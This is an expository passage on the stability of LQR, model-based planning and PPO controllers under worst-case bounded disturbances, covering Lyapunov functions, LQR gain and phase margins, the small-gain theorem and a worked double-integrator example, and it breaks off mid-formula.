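# Stability of LQR, model-based planning and PPO controllers under worst-case disturbances

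## The systems, the controllers and what stability means

A feedback controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors many times a second. Engineers usually tune the rule on a mathematical model so that the machine reaches its target at a low average cost. The controller can do well on the model and still lose control of the machine when a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or an error in the model, pushes in the worst direction at the worst moments. This can happen even when the disturbance is small and stays within limits the engineers specified beforehand.

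The cart-pole, a pole hinged to a cart that rolls left and right on a track, is a standard test case. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to balance a simulated pole. With small random disturbances, the network's cost averaged 3.6 over ten-second runs, compared with 10.2 for a linear controller designed for the worst case. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for the disturbance, within the same bound, that raised the cost most. The linear controller's cost rose to 42.2 but it still brought the cart and pole to rest, whereas the system became unstable under the neural network.

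### Two machines and their equations

The state $x$ of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with future forces, determines how it will move. The cart-pole's state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The control $u$ is a single horizontal force on the cart. No motor acts at the hinge, so the controller can correct the pole only by moving the cart. To return the cart from the right of its target with the pole upright, the controller must first push it further right, so that the pole tips left, and then move the cart left to follow the pole. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, a chapter of MIT course notes, remarks that the state often moves violently away from the target on its way there.

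The planar quadrotor is a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. Its state consists of six numbers (horizontal position, height, tilt and the speed of each), and its two control inputs are the left and right thrusts. The combined thrust lifts the drone, and a difference between the two changes its tilt. Since neither thruster points sideways, the drone has to tilt to move horizontally. Both machines are unstable without a controller, as Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) point out in *safe-control-gym*, a suite of simulated control problems built on them.

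In continuous time the equations of motion have the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, w),$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state and $w$ is the disturbance: everything that enters the dynamics and that the controller does not choose. Wind belongs in $w$, and so does a wrong value for the pole's mass. The nominal dynamics are the equations that the designer works from, normally with $w = 0$. A controller, which the machine learning literature calls a policy, is a function $u = \pi(x)$. Substituting it gives $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x), w)$, the closed loop, in which only $w$ remains free. Nothing in the equation stops $w$ from depending on $x$, and much of the trouble comes from disturbances that do.

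### Stability and how to prove it

Take the target to be $x = 0$: pole upright, cart centred, nothing moving. The target is stable if the state stays close whenever it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it. Exponential stability puts a speed on the convergence. By the definition in *Lyapunov's Method* (2022), an online tutorial, it holds when there are positive numbers $M$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ such that

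$$\|x(0)\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|x(t)\| \le M e^{-\lambda t}\,\|x(0)\| .$$

The rate $\lambda$ determines how fast deviations shrink. The factor $M$ allows them to grow first, as they do in the cart-pole.

Stability in this sense is local because it concerns only starting states within $\delta$ of the target. The region of attraction is the full set of starting states from which the system returns to the target. A controller may return a pole to upright from a tilt of five degrees but fail from thirty.

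Checking the definition directly would take a formula for $x(t)$, and such formulas rarely exist for nonlinear systems, even for a pendulum. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this. A pendulum with friction loses energy whenever it moves, so it must end up at rest, and one can conclude this without ever solving for its path. A Lyapunov function $V(x)$ generalises the energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies

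$$\dot{V}(x) \le -\alpha V(x)$$

for some $\alpha > 0$. Then $V(x(t)) \le V(x(0))\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so $V$ shrinks at least as fast as an exponential. For the common quadratic choice $V = x^T P x$, with $P$ a positive definite matrix, this gives exponential stability with $\lambda = \alpha/2$, and $M$ equal to the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $P$.

Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives a one-dimensional example that also shows how a disturbance affects the proof. The system is $\dot{x} = -x + x^3$. Choosing $V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ gives $\dot{V} = -x^2 + x^4$, which is negative for $0 < |x| < 1$, and the region of attraction is exactly the interval from $-1$ to $1$. If the coefficient of $x^3$ is known only to lie between 3/4 and 3/2, the proof has to work for every value in that range, and the guaranteed region shrinks to $|x| < \sqrt{2/3}$,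 about 0.82.

If the uncertainty is instead a constant push of unknown size, up to 1/4 in either direction, the resting point moves, so the system cannot be proved to converge to zero. A state that starts within about 0.82 of zero is still guaranteed to stay within that distance.

Exponential stability is therefore a sensible demand only when the disturbance fades out as the state approaches its target. State-dependent disturbances do this. The benchmark by Donti and colleagues bounds them by

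$$\|w\|_2 \le \|Cx + Du\|_2$$

with fixed matrices $C$ and $D$, so that the permitted push is large when the machine is far from its target or working hard, and zero when it is at rest there. A linear model with a disturbance bounded in this way is a norm-bounded linear differential inclusion, or NLDI.

### How each controller gets its rule

The controllers compared in that benchmark share a measure of cost,

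$$J = \int_0^\infty \left( x^T Q x + u^T R u \right) dt .$$

The matrix $Q$ penalises deviation from the target, and $R$ penalises control effort. In the usual diagonal form, each entry weights one variable, so a designer who cares more about the pole's angle than the cart's position raises the entry for the angle. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward while control theory minimises a cost, but the two differ only in sign. Yuan and colleagues use the negated quadratic cost, summed over time steps, as the reward.

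The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises $J$ exactly for a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$. The designer solves the Riccati equation,

$$A^T S + S A - S B R^{-1} B^T S + Q = 0,$$

for a positive definite matrix $S$, and the best control is then $u = -Kx$ with $K = R^{-1}B^T S$. The quantity $x^T S x$ is the cost still to be paid from state $x$. It falls at exactly the rate at which the system pays cost, so it also serves as a Lyapunov function for the nominal system. For a cart-pole or a quadrotor, which are not linear, the designer first replaces the equations with their straight-line approximation around the target.

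A simple example is a one-variable model of an unstable machine, $\dot{x} = x + u + w$, with $Q = 3$ and $R = 1$. When $w = 0$, the Riccati equation is $2S - S^2 + 3 = 0$, so $S = 3$ and $u = -3x$. The closed loop is then $\dot{x} = -2x$, which is stable, and the cost from $x = 1$ is 3.

LQR has guaranteed stability margins against certain errors at the control input, but its cost contains no term for the disturbance. It also does not maximise the region of attraction. Tedrake notes that other linear controllers, designed to account for the difference between the linear model and the real system, can achieve a larger region.

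The model-based planner (MBP) of the 2020 benchmark is a neural network $\pi_\theta(x)$ with weights $\theta$. Training requires the equations of motion, which are used to simulate a run from a random starting state and add up its cost. The simplest scheme repeats $x_{k+1} = x_k + h f(x_k, \pi_\theta(x_k))$ with a small time step $h$. Every operation in the run is differentiable, so applying the chain rule backwards from the last step to the first gives the derivative of the total cost with respect to each weight. Gradient descent then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the cost, and the cycle repeats with new starting states.

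The word "planner" makes MBP easy to confuse with model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans while the machine is running. At every step, it computes a sequence of future actions from the current state and applies only the first. MBP does its planning beforehand and only evaluates a network at run time, so it runs much faster. On the cart-pole, Donti and colleagues needed 0.67 seconds to simulate 50 parallel runs with MBP and 647 seconds with a robust form of MPC, which solves an optimisation problem at each new state. Evidence about one method does not carry over to the other, because MPC can revise its plan after an unexpected push, while MBP can respond only with the policy it learned in training.

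Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does without the equations. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop that alternates between running the current policy and improving it. The policy is random during training: the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the action is a draw from that curve. After a batch of runs, the algorithm estimates for each action an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, meaning how much better the run went after that action than the average for that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. If $r_t(\theta)$ is the probability of an action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old, the quantity to maximise is

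$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing more in that round. If the update has made a bad action more likely, the minimum keeps the full penalty. The clipping matters a great deal for training. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

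"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" credits PPO with stability in the sense that training proceeds without collapsing, which does not establish that the closed loop is stable. A smooth training run can still produce a policy that lets the pole fall.

In the simplified example above, the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, so the optimal policy is linear. MBP and PPO should therefore end up close to LQR's $u = -3x$, given enough training and long enough runs. On real machines, they can do better than LQR because they can exploit the nonlinear terms that it discards. But they share LQR's objective, so they aren't optimized for anything that objective leaves out.

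### Average case and worst case

Write $J(\pi, w)$ for the cost of running policy $\pi$ under disturbance $w$. One can then test a controller in three ways:

- on the nominal dynamics, which gives $J(\pi, 0)$
- under random disturbances, which gives the average of $J(\pi, w)$ over some probability distribution
- in the worst case, which gives the largest $J(\pi, w)$ over every allowable $w$, that is, every $w$ within a bound stated in advance.

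For LQR, the random test is closer to the nominal test than to the worst-case one. Tedrake shows in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (2024) that if the disturbance is random noise with mean zero, independent from one moment to the next and independent of the state, it adds a constant to the expected cost but does not change the optimal gain $K$. Designing for average performance under such noise therefore gives the same controller as ignoring the noise.

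The worst case is different because the disturbance can depend on the state. In the earlier system $\dot{x} = x + u + w$ with $u = -3x$, suppose any $w$ with $|w| \le 2.5|x|$ is allowed. If $w$ always has the largest permitted size and a coin toss sets its direction every 0.05 seconds, $x$ grows at rate 0.5 half the time and shrinks at rate 4.5 the other half, so over a long run it decays at a rate of about 2. For $x$ to grow over ten seconds, more than 90% of the 200 tosses would have to push it away from zero, which will not happen by chance in any feasible number of trials. An adversary, meaning a procedure that picks allowable disturbances to maximise the cost, sets $w = 2.5x$ throughout. The closed loop is then $\dot{x} = 0.5x$, and after ten seconds the deviation is 148 times its starting size.

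A stronger gain fixes this. With $u = -5x$, the worst the adversary can do is $\dot{x} = -1.5x$, which is stable. This gain raises the nominal cost from 3 to 3.5, so a procedure that minimizes only nominal cost would not select it.

Tedrake derives the general version by adding an adversary to the LQR problem. The controller minimises the quadratic cost, and the adversary maximises it subject to a penalty of $\gamma^2 w^T w$ on the disturbance $w$. The solution is a Riccati equation with one extra term. The most damaging disturbance is a fixed matrix times the state, so it acts as a second linear feedback loop working against the controller. If $\gamma$ is too small, disturbances are penalised too lightly and the equation has no positive definite solution. The smallest $\gamma$ for which such a solution exists is the lowest $L_2$ gain that any controller can achieve for the system, where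 $\gamma^2$ bounds the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. For linear systems this gain is the $H_\infty$ norm.

Besides being cautious, worst-case design is practical because it needs only a set of possible disturbances. A statement such as "the drone will not crash in gusts below 35 mph" is easier to write down and defend than a full probability distribution over gusts. Tedrake gives the standard objections that minimising an expected cost guarantees nothing about performance in any particular case, and that guarding against the worst case can make a controller needlessly conservative if the worst case never occurs. The weight a worst-case failure deserves depends on whether the machine could really meet the disturbances that the bound allows.

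### What a simulated run can establish

Cost is an unreliable guide to stability. A stable system with a large $M$ may accumulate a huge cost on its way back to the target, while an unstable one may have a low cost if it diverges slowly. A deviation that grows at 5% a second, for example, is only 65% larger after ten seconds. Donti and colleagues called a method unstable when its cost was orders of magnitude higher than the others'. This criterion can leave stability unresolved. Under attack, the cost of their PPO policy on the cart-pole rose from 7.2 to 172.1. They did not label it unstable, but in the sample trajectory they plot, the system neither diverges nor clearly converges within ten seconds, so it is unknown whether it would have recovered later.

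A simulation also covers only the starting states and disturbances that somebody tried. A single run that diverges under an allowable disturbance refutes a claim of stability, but a run that stays bounded proves much less, because the adversary's search is imperfect and may have missed a disturbance that causes divergence. A Lyapunov function that decreases under every allowable disturbance rules out divergence for all of them, but only inside the region where the model and the disturbance bound hold.

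Most of the proofs assume that the controller acts continuously, but simulators and onboard computers work in steps and hold each command until the next. Donti and colleagues used steps of 0.05 seconds for the cart-pole and 0.02 seconds for the quadrotor. They chose steps short enough to approximate continuous time but long enough that the non-robust controllers would have time to go unstable in a 200-step run. The physics engine behind *safe-control-gym* can take much shorter steps, at 1,000 per second. Holding a command acts as a delay, which can destabilise a loop even without a disturbance. In the one-variable system, $u = -3x$ stays stable only if the computer updates the command at least every 0.69 seconds or so. For $u = -5x$, the gain that withstood the adversary, the limit is about 0.41 seconds.

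## Theory: which disturbances can destabilise a linear-quadratic regulator

LQR's cost has no term for the disturbance, but the controller that minimises it tolerates large errors at the plant input, the point where the command enters the machine (the "plant"). A short proof shows that this holds for every choice of $Q$ and every diagonal $R$. The tolerance does not extend to errors elsewhere in the equations of motion, such as a force that grows with the machine's position or tilt.

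### The guarantee at the plant input

Suppose every command reaches the motors multiplied by a factor $k$. A weak battery might make $k$ equal to 0.8. The gain margin is the range of $k$ over which the closed loop stays stable. The phase margin is the largest angle by which a sine-wave command can arrive late or early without making the loop unstable, where 360 degrees is a full cycle.

If the controller measures the whole state and $R$ is diagonal, continuous-time LQR has a gain margin from one half to infinity and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, in each input separately. *On the Robustness of the Linear Quadratic Regulator via Perturbation Analysis* (Chen, 2014) credits Rudolf Kalman with the underlying identity, which he published for a single input in 1964. It credits Safonov and Athans with the phase margin for several inputs, in 1977.

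The proof starts from a thought experiment. Cut the loop at the plant input and inject a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and comes back multiplied by $-L(j\omega)$, where

$$L(s) = K\,G(s), \qquad G(s) = (sI-A)^{-1}B .$$

The complex number $L(j\omega)$ describes how the trip changes the wave's size and timing. The injected wave minus the returning one is $1+L(j\omega)$ times the injected wave, so engineers call $1+L$ the return difference. When it is zero, the returning wave can replace the injected one, and the loop oscillates indefinitely without an injected wave. A loop that changes gradually from stable to unstable must pass through this condition.

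Kalman's identity keeps the return difference away from zero. Rearranging the Riccati equation gives

$$(-sI-A^T)S + S(sI-A) = Q - K^TRK .$$

Multiply this on the left by $B^T(-sI-A^T)^{-1}$ and on the right by $(sI-A)^{-1}B$, use $B^TS = RK$, and set $s = j\omega$. After collecting terms,

$$(I+L(j\omega))^*R\,(I+L(j\omega)) = R + G(j\omega)^*Q\,G(j\omega),$$

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The term with $Q$ cannot be negative, so for a single input $|1+L(j\omega)| \ge 1$ at every frequency.

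The gain and phase margins both follow from $|1+L(j\omega)| \ge 1$. With an extra factor $k$ in the loop, the system is on the border of instability when $kL(j\omega) = -1$. Then $|1+L(j\omega)|$ would equal $|1-1/k|$, which is less than 1 for every $k$ above one half, so this cannot happen for those values of $k$. With an extra phase shift $\varphi$, reaching the border would require $|1+L(j\omega)| = 2\sin(\varphi/2)$, which is likewise impossible for every angle below 60 degrees because the right-hand side is less than 1. The lecture notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* present the same argument as a picture: the curve that $L(j\omega)$ traces in the complex plane never enters the circle of radius 1 around the point $-1$.

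The system from the previous section, $\dot x = x + u$ with $u = -3x$, exceeds the guaranteed margins: it stays stable for any $k$ above 1/3 and has a phase margin of about 70 degrees. As $Q$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal gain falls from 3 to 2. The lower limit on $k$ and the phase margin then approach the guaranteed values of 1/2 and 60 degrees, so no better general guarantee is possible.

A Lyapunov function gives the gain margin more directly. Take $V = x^TSx$, the cost still to pay on the nominal dynamics. For a single input with $R = r$ and a factor $k$ on the command $u = -Kx$,

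$$\dot V = -x^TQx - (2k-1)\,r u^2 ,$$

which is negative for any $k \ge 1/2$ if $Q$ is positive definite. Nothing in this calculation requires $k$ to stay constant. It therefore covers a disturbance at the plant input that an adversary picks afresh at every moment, as long as the disturbance never exceeds half the size of the command. In the earlier example, the adversary could push with $2.5|x|$ against a command of $3|x|$. That is 83% of the command, well outside the guarantee and, as it turned out, enough to make the system unstable.

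The cart-pole and the planar quadrotor are not linear, but the control enters their equations linearly. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, proved the same margins for optimal controllers of all such systems. They assumed exact measurement of the full state, a quadratic control penalty without cross terms, and an optimal cost that varies smoothly with the state. By their condition, if the cost contains $u^4$ instead of $u^2$, the guaranteed tolerance for a loss of gain drops from a half to a quarter. MBP and PPO are meant to approximate a nonlinear optimal controller on these machines, but the theorem covers only the exact optimum, so it does not guarantee the margins for a neural network whose average cost is close to optimal.

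The guarantee has practical value for errors at the input. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture handout, describes a magnetic levitation device whose designer finds the LQR gain that stabilises it with the least effort, then triples that gain. The resulting controller has a phase margin slightly above 80 degrees. A conventional controller acting on position and velocity has less than 30, and a state-feedback controller designed by pole placement, in which the engineer chooses the decay rates directly, has about 70. All three need similar peak commands.

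### Parameter errors and cheap control

Soroka and Shaked (1984), in *On the robustness of LQ regulators*, showed that small changes in a system's parameters can nevertheless lead to fast unstable motion. Chen works through their example, which has two variables and one input:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -2x_2 + u .$$

Both variables decay without control. To keep them equal, the designer minimises the integral of $(x_1-x_2)^2 + ru^2$. A small $r$ penalises control only lightly. With $q = \sqrt{4+1/r}$ and $d = \sqrt{5+2q}$, the optimal gains are $k_1 = 1+q-d$ on $x_1$ and $k_2 = 2d-q-4$ on $x_2$.

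Now suppose the input really acts on $x_1$ with strength $1+\varepsilon$, while its effect on $x_2$ is as the designer assumed. The closed loop is stable if and only if both coefficients after $s^2$ are positive in

$$s^2 + (d+\varepsilon k_1)s + (q+2\varepsilon k_1).$$

A sufficiently negative $\varepsilon$ makes one of them negative. Chen's formulas give the following limits.

| Control weight $r$ | Gains on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Loss of strength on $x_1$ that destabilises | Loss that the general LQR theorem covers |
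|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 6.2 and −4.1 | 82% | 17% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 87 and −75 | 17% | 6.5% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 956 and −914 | 4.7% | 2.2% |

The instability is also fast. With $r = 10^{-6}$ and a 10% loss, the deviation grows at a rate of about 25 per second, doubling roughly every 0.03 seconds, even though the plant would come to rest if the controller were switched off.

The effect arises because the gains on the two variables grow in opposite directions as the penalty on control effort shrinks, and the two large terms nearly cancel. An error that scales both entries of $B$ by the same factor preserves the cancellation and is equivalent to the factor $k$ at the plant input, but an error in only one entry upsets it. In the cart-pole, a wrong value for the pole's length causes an error of this type, because it changes how strongly the force tips the pole but not how strongly it accelerates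 the cart.

Chen's interpretation of the example is more reassuring. One can describe the changed plant as the original plant with a frequency-dependent factor at its input, and LQR tolerates any such factor whose real part stays at or above one half. This more general theorem covers the losses in the last column of the table, which are always smaller than the losses that destabilise the system, so Soroka and Shaked's example does not contradict it. Chen and Holohan (2014), in *Robustness results of LQR-based systems with structured uncertainty*, concluded that the robustness properties are "preserved in a general sense", but warned designers who favour high gains.

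This defence of the theorem is correct but of little use to an engineer. Both columns tend to zero as the control weight shrinks, so the tolerance that the theorem guarantees can be smaller than the uncertainty in the plant model. Chen responds similarly to a second example, from Zhang et al. (1996), in which a gain error of $2/\sqrt{r}$ destabilises the loop. Here $r$ is a weight on the state, so at $r = 10{,}000$ an error of 2% is enough. Chen objects that the state weight is singular and that the theorem's conditions fail, which means the example does not contradict the theorem, but the loop is still sensitive to small gain errors.

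### Coupled weights and measurement errors

The requirement that $R$ be diagonal matters for machines with several inputs, such as the quadrotor with its two thrusters. A non-diagonal $R$ makes the penalty on one input depend on the other. Kashyap and Lessard (2023), in *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators*, point to known systems where, with such an $R$, an arbitrarily small change in a single input can destabilise the closed loop.

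*Stability robustness of linear quadratic regulators* (2016) gives a more optimistic result, with guaranteed margins for general weights, and Chen's thesis states them explicitly. Let $\alpha$ be the square root of the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of $R$. Then each input has at least a gain margin from $1/(1+\alpha)$ to $1/(1-\alpha)$ and a phase margin of $2\arcsin(\alpha/2)$. When $\alpha = 1$, these are the classical margins.

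The bound can be very pessimistic. Chen tested it on a model of two carts joined by springs, with the smaller eigenvalue of $R$ equal to 0.35 times the larger ($\alpha \approx 0.59$). The bound guaranteed only a lower gain limit of 0.63 and a phase margin of 34 degrees. The margins computed from the return difference were 0.50004 and 59.99 degrees, practically unchanged. For ten randomly generated systems, the smallest value of the return difference was between 0.65 and 0.96, while the bounds ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Random systems may not include the worst case, which an adversary would look for, but the designer can avoid the problem by keeping $R$ diagonal.

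Even with a diagonal $R$, the regulator can be vulnerable to coupling between inputs if the entries of $R$ are very unequal. If part of one thruster's command leaks into the other, Chen's sufficient condition for stability limits the square of the leaked fraction to the ratio of the two weights. With a ratio of 1 to 100, the condition guarantees stability only for leaks of up to 10% in the unfavourable direction. The separate margins for each input miss this weakness because each is calculated as if the other input were perfect.

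The margins also apply at the plant input, not at the sensors. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) combines LQR with a disturbance estimator to suppress a rolling oscillation in aircraft. The margins at the inputs are those of LQR, but at the yaw-rate measurement, which feeds the estimator, the loop has a finite upper gain limit of 32 decibels, a factor of about 40. A rival design with no general guarantee had equally large input margins on this aircraft model. LQR's advantage was that its guarantee holds at every flight condition without a separate check. If the controller must estimate the state, and not just the disturbance, from noisy measurements (the LQG problem), there is no general guarantee.

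### Sampled controllers

LQR loses some of its stability margin when a computer updates the command at intervals. Oranc and Phillips note in *Improving Stability Margins in Discrete-Time LQG Controllers* that discrete-time LQR lacks the margin guarantee of continuous-time LQR but approaches it as the sampling period goes to zero.

The discrete Riccati equation shows why. For a single input, the inequality for the return difference becomes

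$$|1+L|^2 \ge \frac{r}{r+b^TSb},$$

where $b$ is now the effect of holding one unit of command for one step. The right-hand side is below 1, and it approaches 1 as the step shrinks.

Suppose the earlier example, $\dot x = x+u$, is controlled in discrete time steps, with the weights 3 and 1 multiplied by the step length. With steps of 0.05 seconds, as in the benchmark's cart-pole simulations, the guaranteed gain range shrinks from $(0.5, \infty)$ to about $(0.52, 14)$, and the guaranteed phase margin falls from 60 to 55 degrees. With steps of 0.5 seconds, the gain range is $(0.68, 1.9)$ and the phase margin is 28 degrees.

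The loss of the infinite upper limit matters because engineers usually increase the gain when a controller is too weak to resist a disturbance.

### Pushes that fade and pushes that grow with the state

Gain and phase errors are changes to the controller's own command. Wind, friction and modelling errors can enter anywhere, so the analysis needs a way to handle a general $w$. Write the closed loop as $\dot x = A_cx + Ew$, where $A_c = A-BK$ is stable and $E$ describes where the disturbance enters. The solution is

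$$x(t) = e^{A_ct}x(0) + \int_0^t e^{A_c(t-\tau)}E\,w(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The effect of each disturbance on the state decays exponentially. If the total energy $\int\|w\|^2dt$ is finite, the energy remaining after time $T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, so the state converges to zero. An adversary with a fixed energy budget can therefore cause a high quadratic cost during the transient but cannot destabilise the loop, however it times the disturbances.

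For $\dot x = -2x+w$ one can compute how expensive. Differentiating $x^2$ and integrating gives

$$\int_0^\infty x^2\,dt \;\le\; \tfrac12x(0)^2 + \tfrac14\int_0^\infty w^2\,dt ,$$

so the $L_2$ gain from $w$ to $x$ is one half. A steady wind has infinite energy, but it does not cause divergence either. If $|w|$ never exceeds $d$, the state ends up within $d/2$ of the target. These conclusions depend on linearity. A single strong gust can carry a real cart-pole out of its region of attraction.

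Under a state-dependent bound such as $|w| \le \delta|x|$, a larger deviation permits a larger disturbance, which can increase the deviation further. For example, $w = \delta x$ changes the closed loop to $\dot x = -2x+\delta x$. This disturbance has the same effect on the dynamics as an error in the matrix $A$, so stability depends on $\delta$.

The small-gain theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Let $z$ be an output of the closed loop, for example the state or a combination of state and command, and write $\|z\|_2$ for the square root of its energy. Suppose

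$$\|z\|_2 \le \gamma\|w\|_2 + c\,\|x(0)\| \quad\text{and}\quad \|w(t)\| \le \delta\|z(t)\| \text{ at all times.}$$

If $\gamma\delta < 1$, the system is stable under every such disturbance. To prove it, substitute the second condition into the first over a finite time interval, which gives $\|z\|_2 \le \gamma\delta\|z\|_2 + c\|x(0)\|$ and hence

$$\|z\|_2 \le \frac{c\,\|x(0)\|}{1-\gamma\delta}.$$

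The bound is the same for every interval, so the total energy of $z$ is finite. The energy of $w$ is therefore also finite, and the earlier argument for finite-energy disturbances applies. In the example, $\gamma = 1/2$, so the theorem guarantees stability for every $\delta$ below 2. The disturbance $w = 2.5x$ exceeds this limit.

The theorem can be conservative because it uses only the sizes of the signals and assumes the worst possible timing. If $\gamma\delta \ge 1$, some disturbance whose energy stays within $\delta^2$ times that of $z$ will prevent convergence. However, that disturbance may have to depend on past values of $z$, as the force from a spring with friction can depend on past motion, and the real disturbance may not.

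Kashyap and Lessard prove LQR's margins as a special case of its tolerance to disturbances at the plant input. The inequality $|1+L| \ge 1$ is the same as $|1/(1+L)| \le 1$, where $1/(1+L)$ is the sensitivity. When a disturbance $w$ is added to the control signal $u$, the sensitivity maps $w$ to the total signal $u+w$ that the plant receives. This map has a gain of at most 1, so the loop tolerates any $w$ that is smaller than $u+w$ by a fixed proportion. Multiplying $u$ by $k$ is the same as adding $w = (k-1)u$, so the condition becomes $|k-1| < |k|$, which holds exactly when $k$ exceeds one half.

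In *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) require the linear controller to keep the state within safety limits. Minimising the LQR cost over only the gains that meet this requirement does not guarantee a sensitivity below 1, so they also limit its peak to $\gamma$. For a single input, the phase margin is then at least $2\arcsin(1/(2\gamma))$ and the upper gain margin at least $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$. With $\gamma = 2$, these minimums are 29 degrees and a factor of 2.

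### A worked example: the double integrator

A cart of unit mass on a frictionless track, without a pole, obeys

$$\ddot x = u + w .$$

Engineers call it a double integrator because the position is the force integrated twice. Let the cost be the integral of $x^2 + ru^2$. The Riccati equation then has a solution in closed form, and the optimal command is

$$u = -r^{-1/2}\,x - \sqrt2\,r^{-1/4}\,\dot x .$$

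The first term acts as a spring that pulls the cart to the target, and the second acts as a damper. A larger $r$ penalises control effort more heavily and makes the spring softer.

Let the allowable disturbance be any force with $|w| \le \delta|x|$. The response of the position to a sinusoidal force of frequency $\omega$ has size

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/r+\omega^4}},$$

which is largest at $\omega = 0$, where it equals $\sqrt r$. This is the $L_2$ gain, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for $\delta < 1/\sqrt r$. The limit is exact here. The force $w = \delta x$ is a spring that pushes the cart away from the target, and once it is stiffer than the controller's spring, no amount of damping will bring the cart back.

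With $r = 100$ the gains are 0.1 and 0.447, and the limit is $\delta = 0.1$. If the true bound is $\delta = 0.2$ and the adversary applies $w = 0.2x$, the growth rate $\lambda$ is the positive root of $\lambda^2+0.447\lambda-0.1 = 0$, about 0.164 per second. A cart that starts from rest at $x = 1$ is about 4 units from the origin after ten seconds and still accelerating. As with the coin tosses in the previous section, a force of the same size that switches sign rapidly averages out, and the cart returns at nearly its nominal rate, so a test with random disturbances would not reveal the instability.

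This weakness does not show up in the classical margins either. The loop stays stable when the command is multiplied by any positive factor, and its phase margin is 65 degrees, so it looks very robust by these measures alone. However, the force $0.2x$ is not a multiple of the command, which depends on velocity as well as position. When the cart moves slowly, the command is only about $0.1|x|$, half the size of the disturbance.

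A stiffer controller solves the problem but has a higher quadratic cost. The table compares the optimal gains with two alternatives. All costs are for a system starting at rest at $x = 1$, with $r = 100$.

| Gains on position and velocity | Stable for $\delta$ below | Cost with $w = 0$ | Cost with $w = 0.2x$ | Longest tolerable delay in the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.447 (LQR) | 0.1 | 4.47 | infinite | 2.3 s |
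| 0.3 and 0.775 | 0.3 | 7.75 | 25.8 | 1.3 s |
| 0.3 and 1.73 | 0.3 | 5.77 | 46.2 | 0.85 s |

The second row contains the gains that LQR would choose if the designer set $r$ to about 11. This way of tripling the tolerance raises the nominal cost by 73%. The third row keeps the same spring but uses the damper that minimises nominal cost for that stiffness, which limits the increase to 29%. Retuning the weights of an ordinary LQR may therefore raise the nominal cost more than necessary, which is an argument for searching directly among the gains that are stable for every allowable disturbance, as a robust LQR does. However, the third controller performs worse than the second under the actual disturbance because heavy damping slows the return, so the choice between them depends on how much the disturbed case matters to the designer.

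In this example, lowering the penalty on the command improves robustness. The MIT lecture describes the opposite effect for a relative plant error, where the true response to the command is $(1+\Delta)$ times the modelled one and $\Delta$ can be any complex number up to a given size and can vary with frequency. The small-gain condition for this error limits the size of $L/(1+L)$, which is the response of the command to a disturbance at the plant input. A larger penalty tends to reduce this response, so the lecture recommends raising it.

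In the double integrator, the loop tolerates a relative error of up to about 79% for every $r$ if the error is the same size at all frequencies, because changing $r$ only changes the time scale. The choice of $r$ does matter for errors that grow with frequency, such as a delay. The soft LQR tolerates a delay of 2.3 seconds, and the stiffer controllers tolerate less (last column of the table). Which controller is more robust therefore depends on the disturbance. A designer who fears an unmodelled force that grows with position should lower $r$, and one who fears slow motors should raise it. Soroka and Shaked's example resembles the slow-motor case, although the error there was in a constant parameter.

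### The nominal cost of robustness

The table raises the question of how much nominal performance a designer must give up in general. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, studied it for the discrete-time system

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + \delta_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise of variance $\sigma_w^2$ and an adversary chooses $\delta_t$. This is the game from the previous section, in which the adversary pays a penalty of $\gamma^2\|\delta_t\|^2$, with random noise added and the cost averaged over it. A large $\gamma$ means a weak adversary, and in the limit the controller becomes LQR.

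The best strategy for the adversary is again linear feedback:

$$\delta_t = (\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P\,(Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t),$$

with $P$ the solution of a modified Riccati equation. Without noise, this has the same effect as replacing $A$ and $B$ by slightly different matrices. Designing against an adversary who adds forces therefore amounts to designing for a particular error in the model.

Lee and colleagues then compared the nominal cost of this controller, that is, its average cost under the random noise alone, with that of LQR. When $\gamma$ is large enough, the difference is at most of order

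$$\sigma_w^2\,\gamma^{-4}\,\nu^{-1}$$

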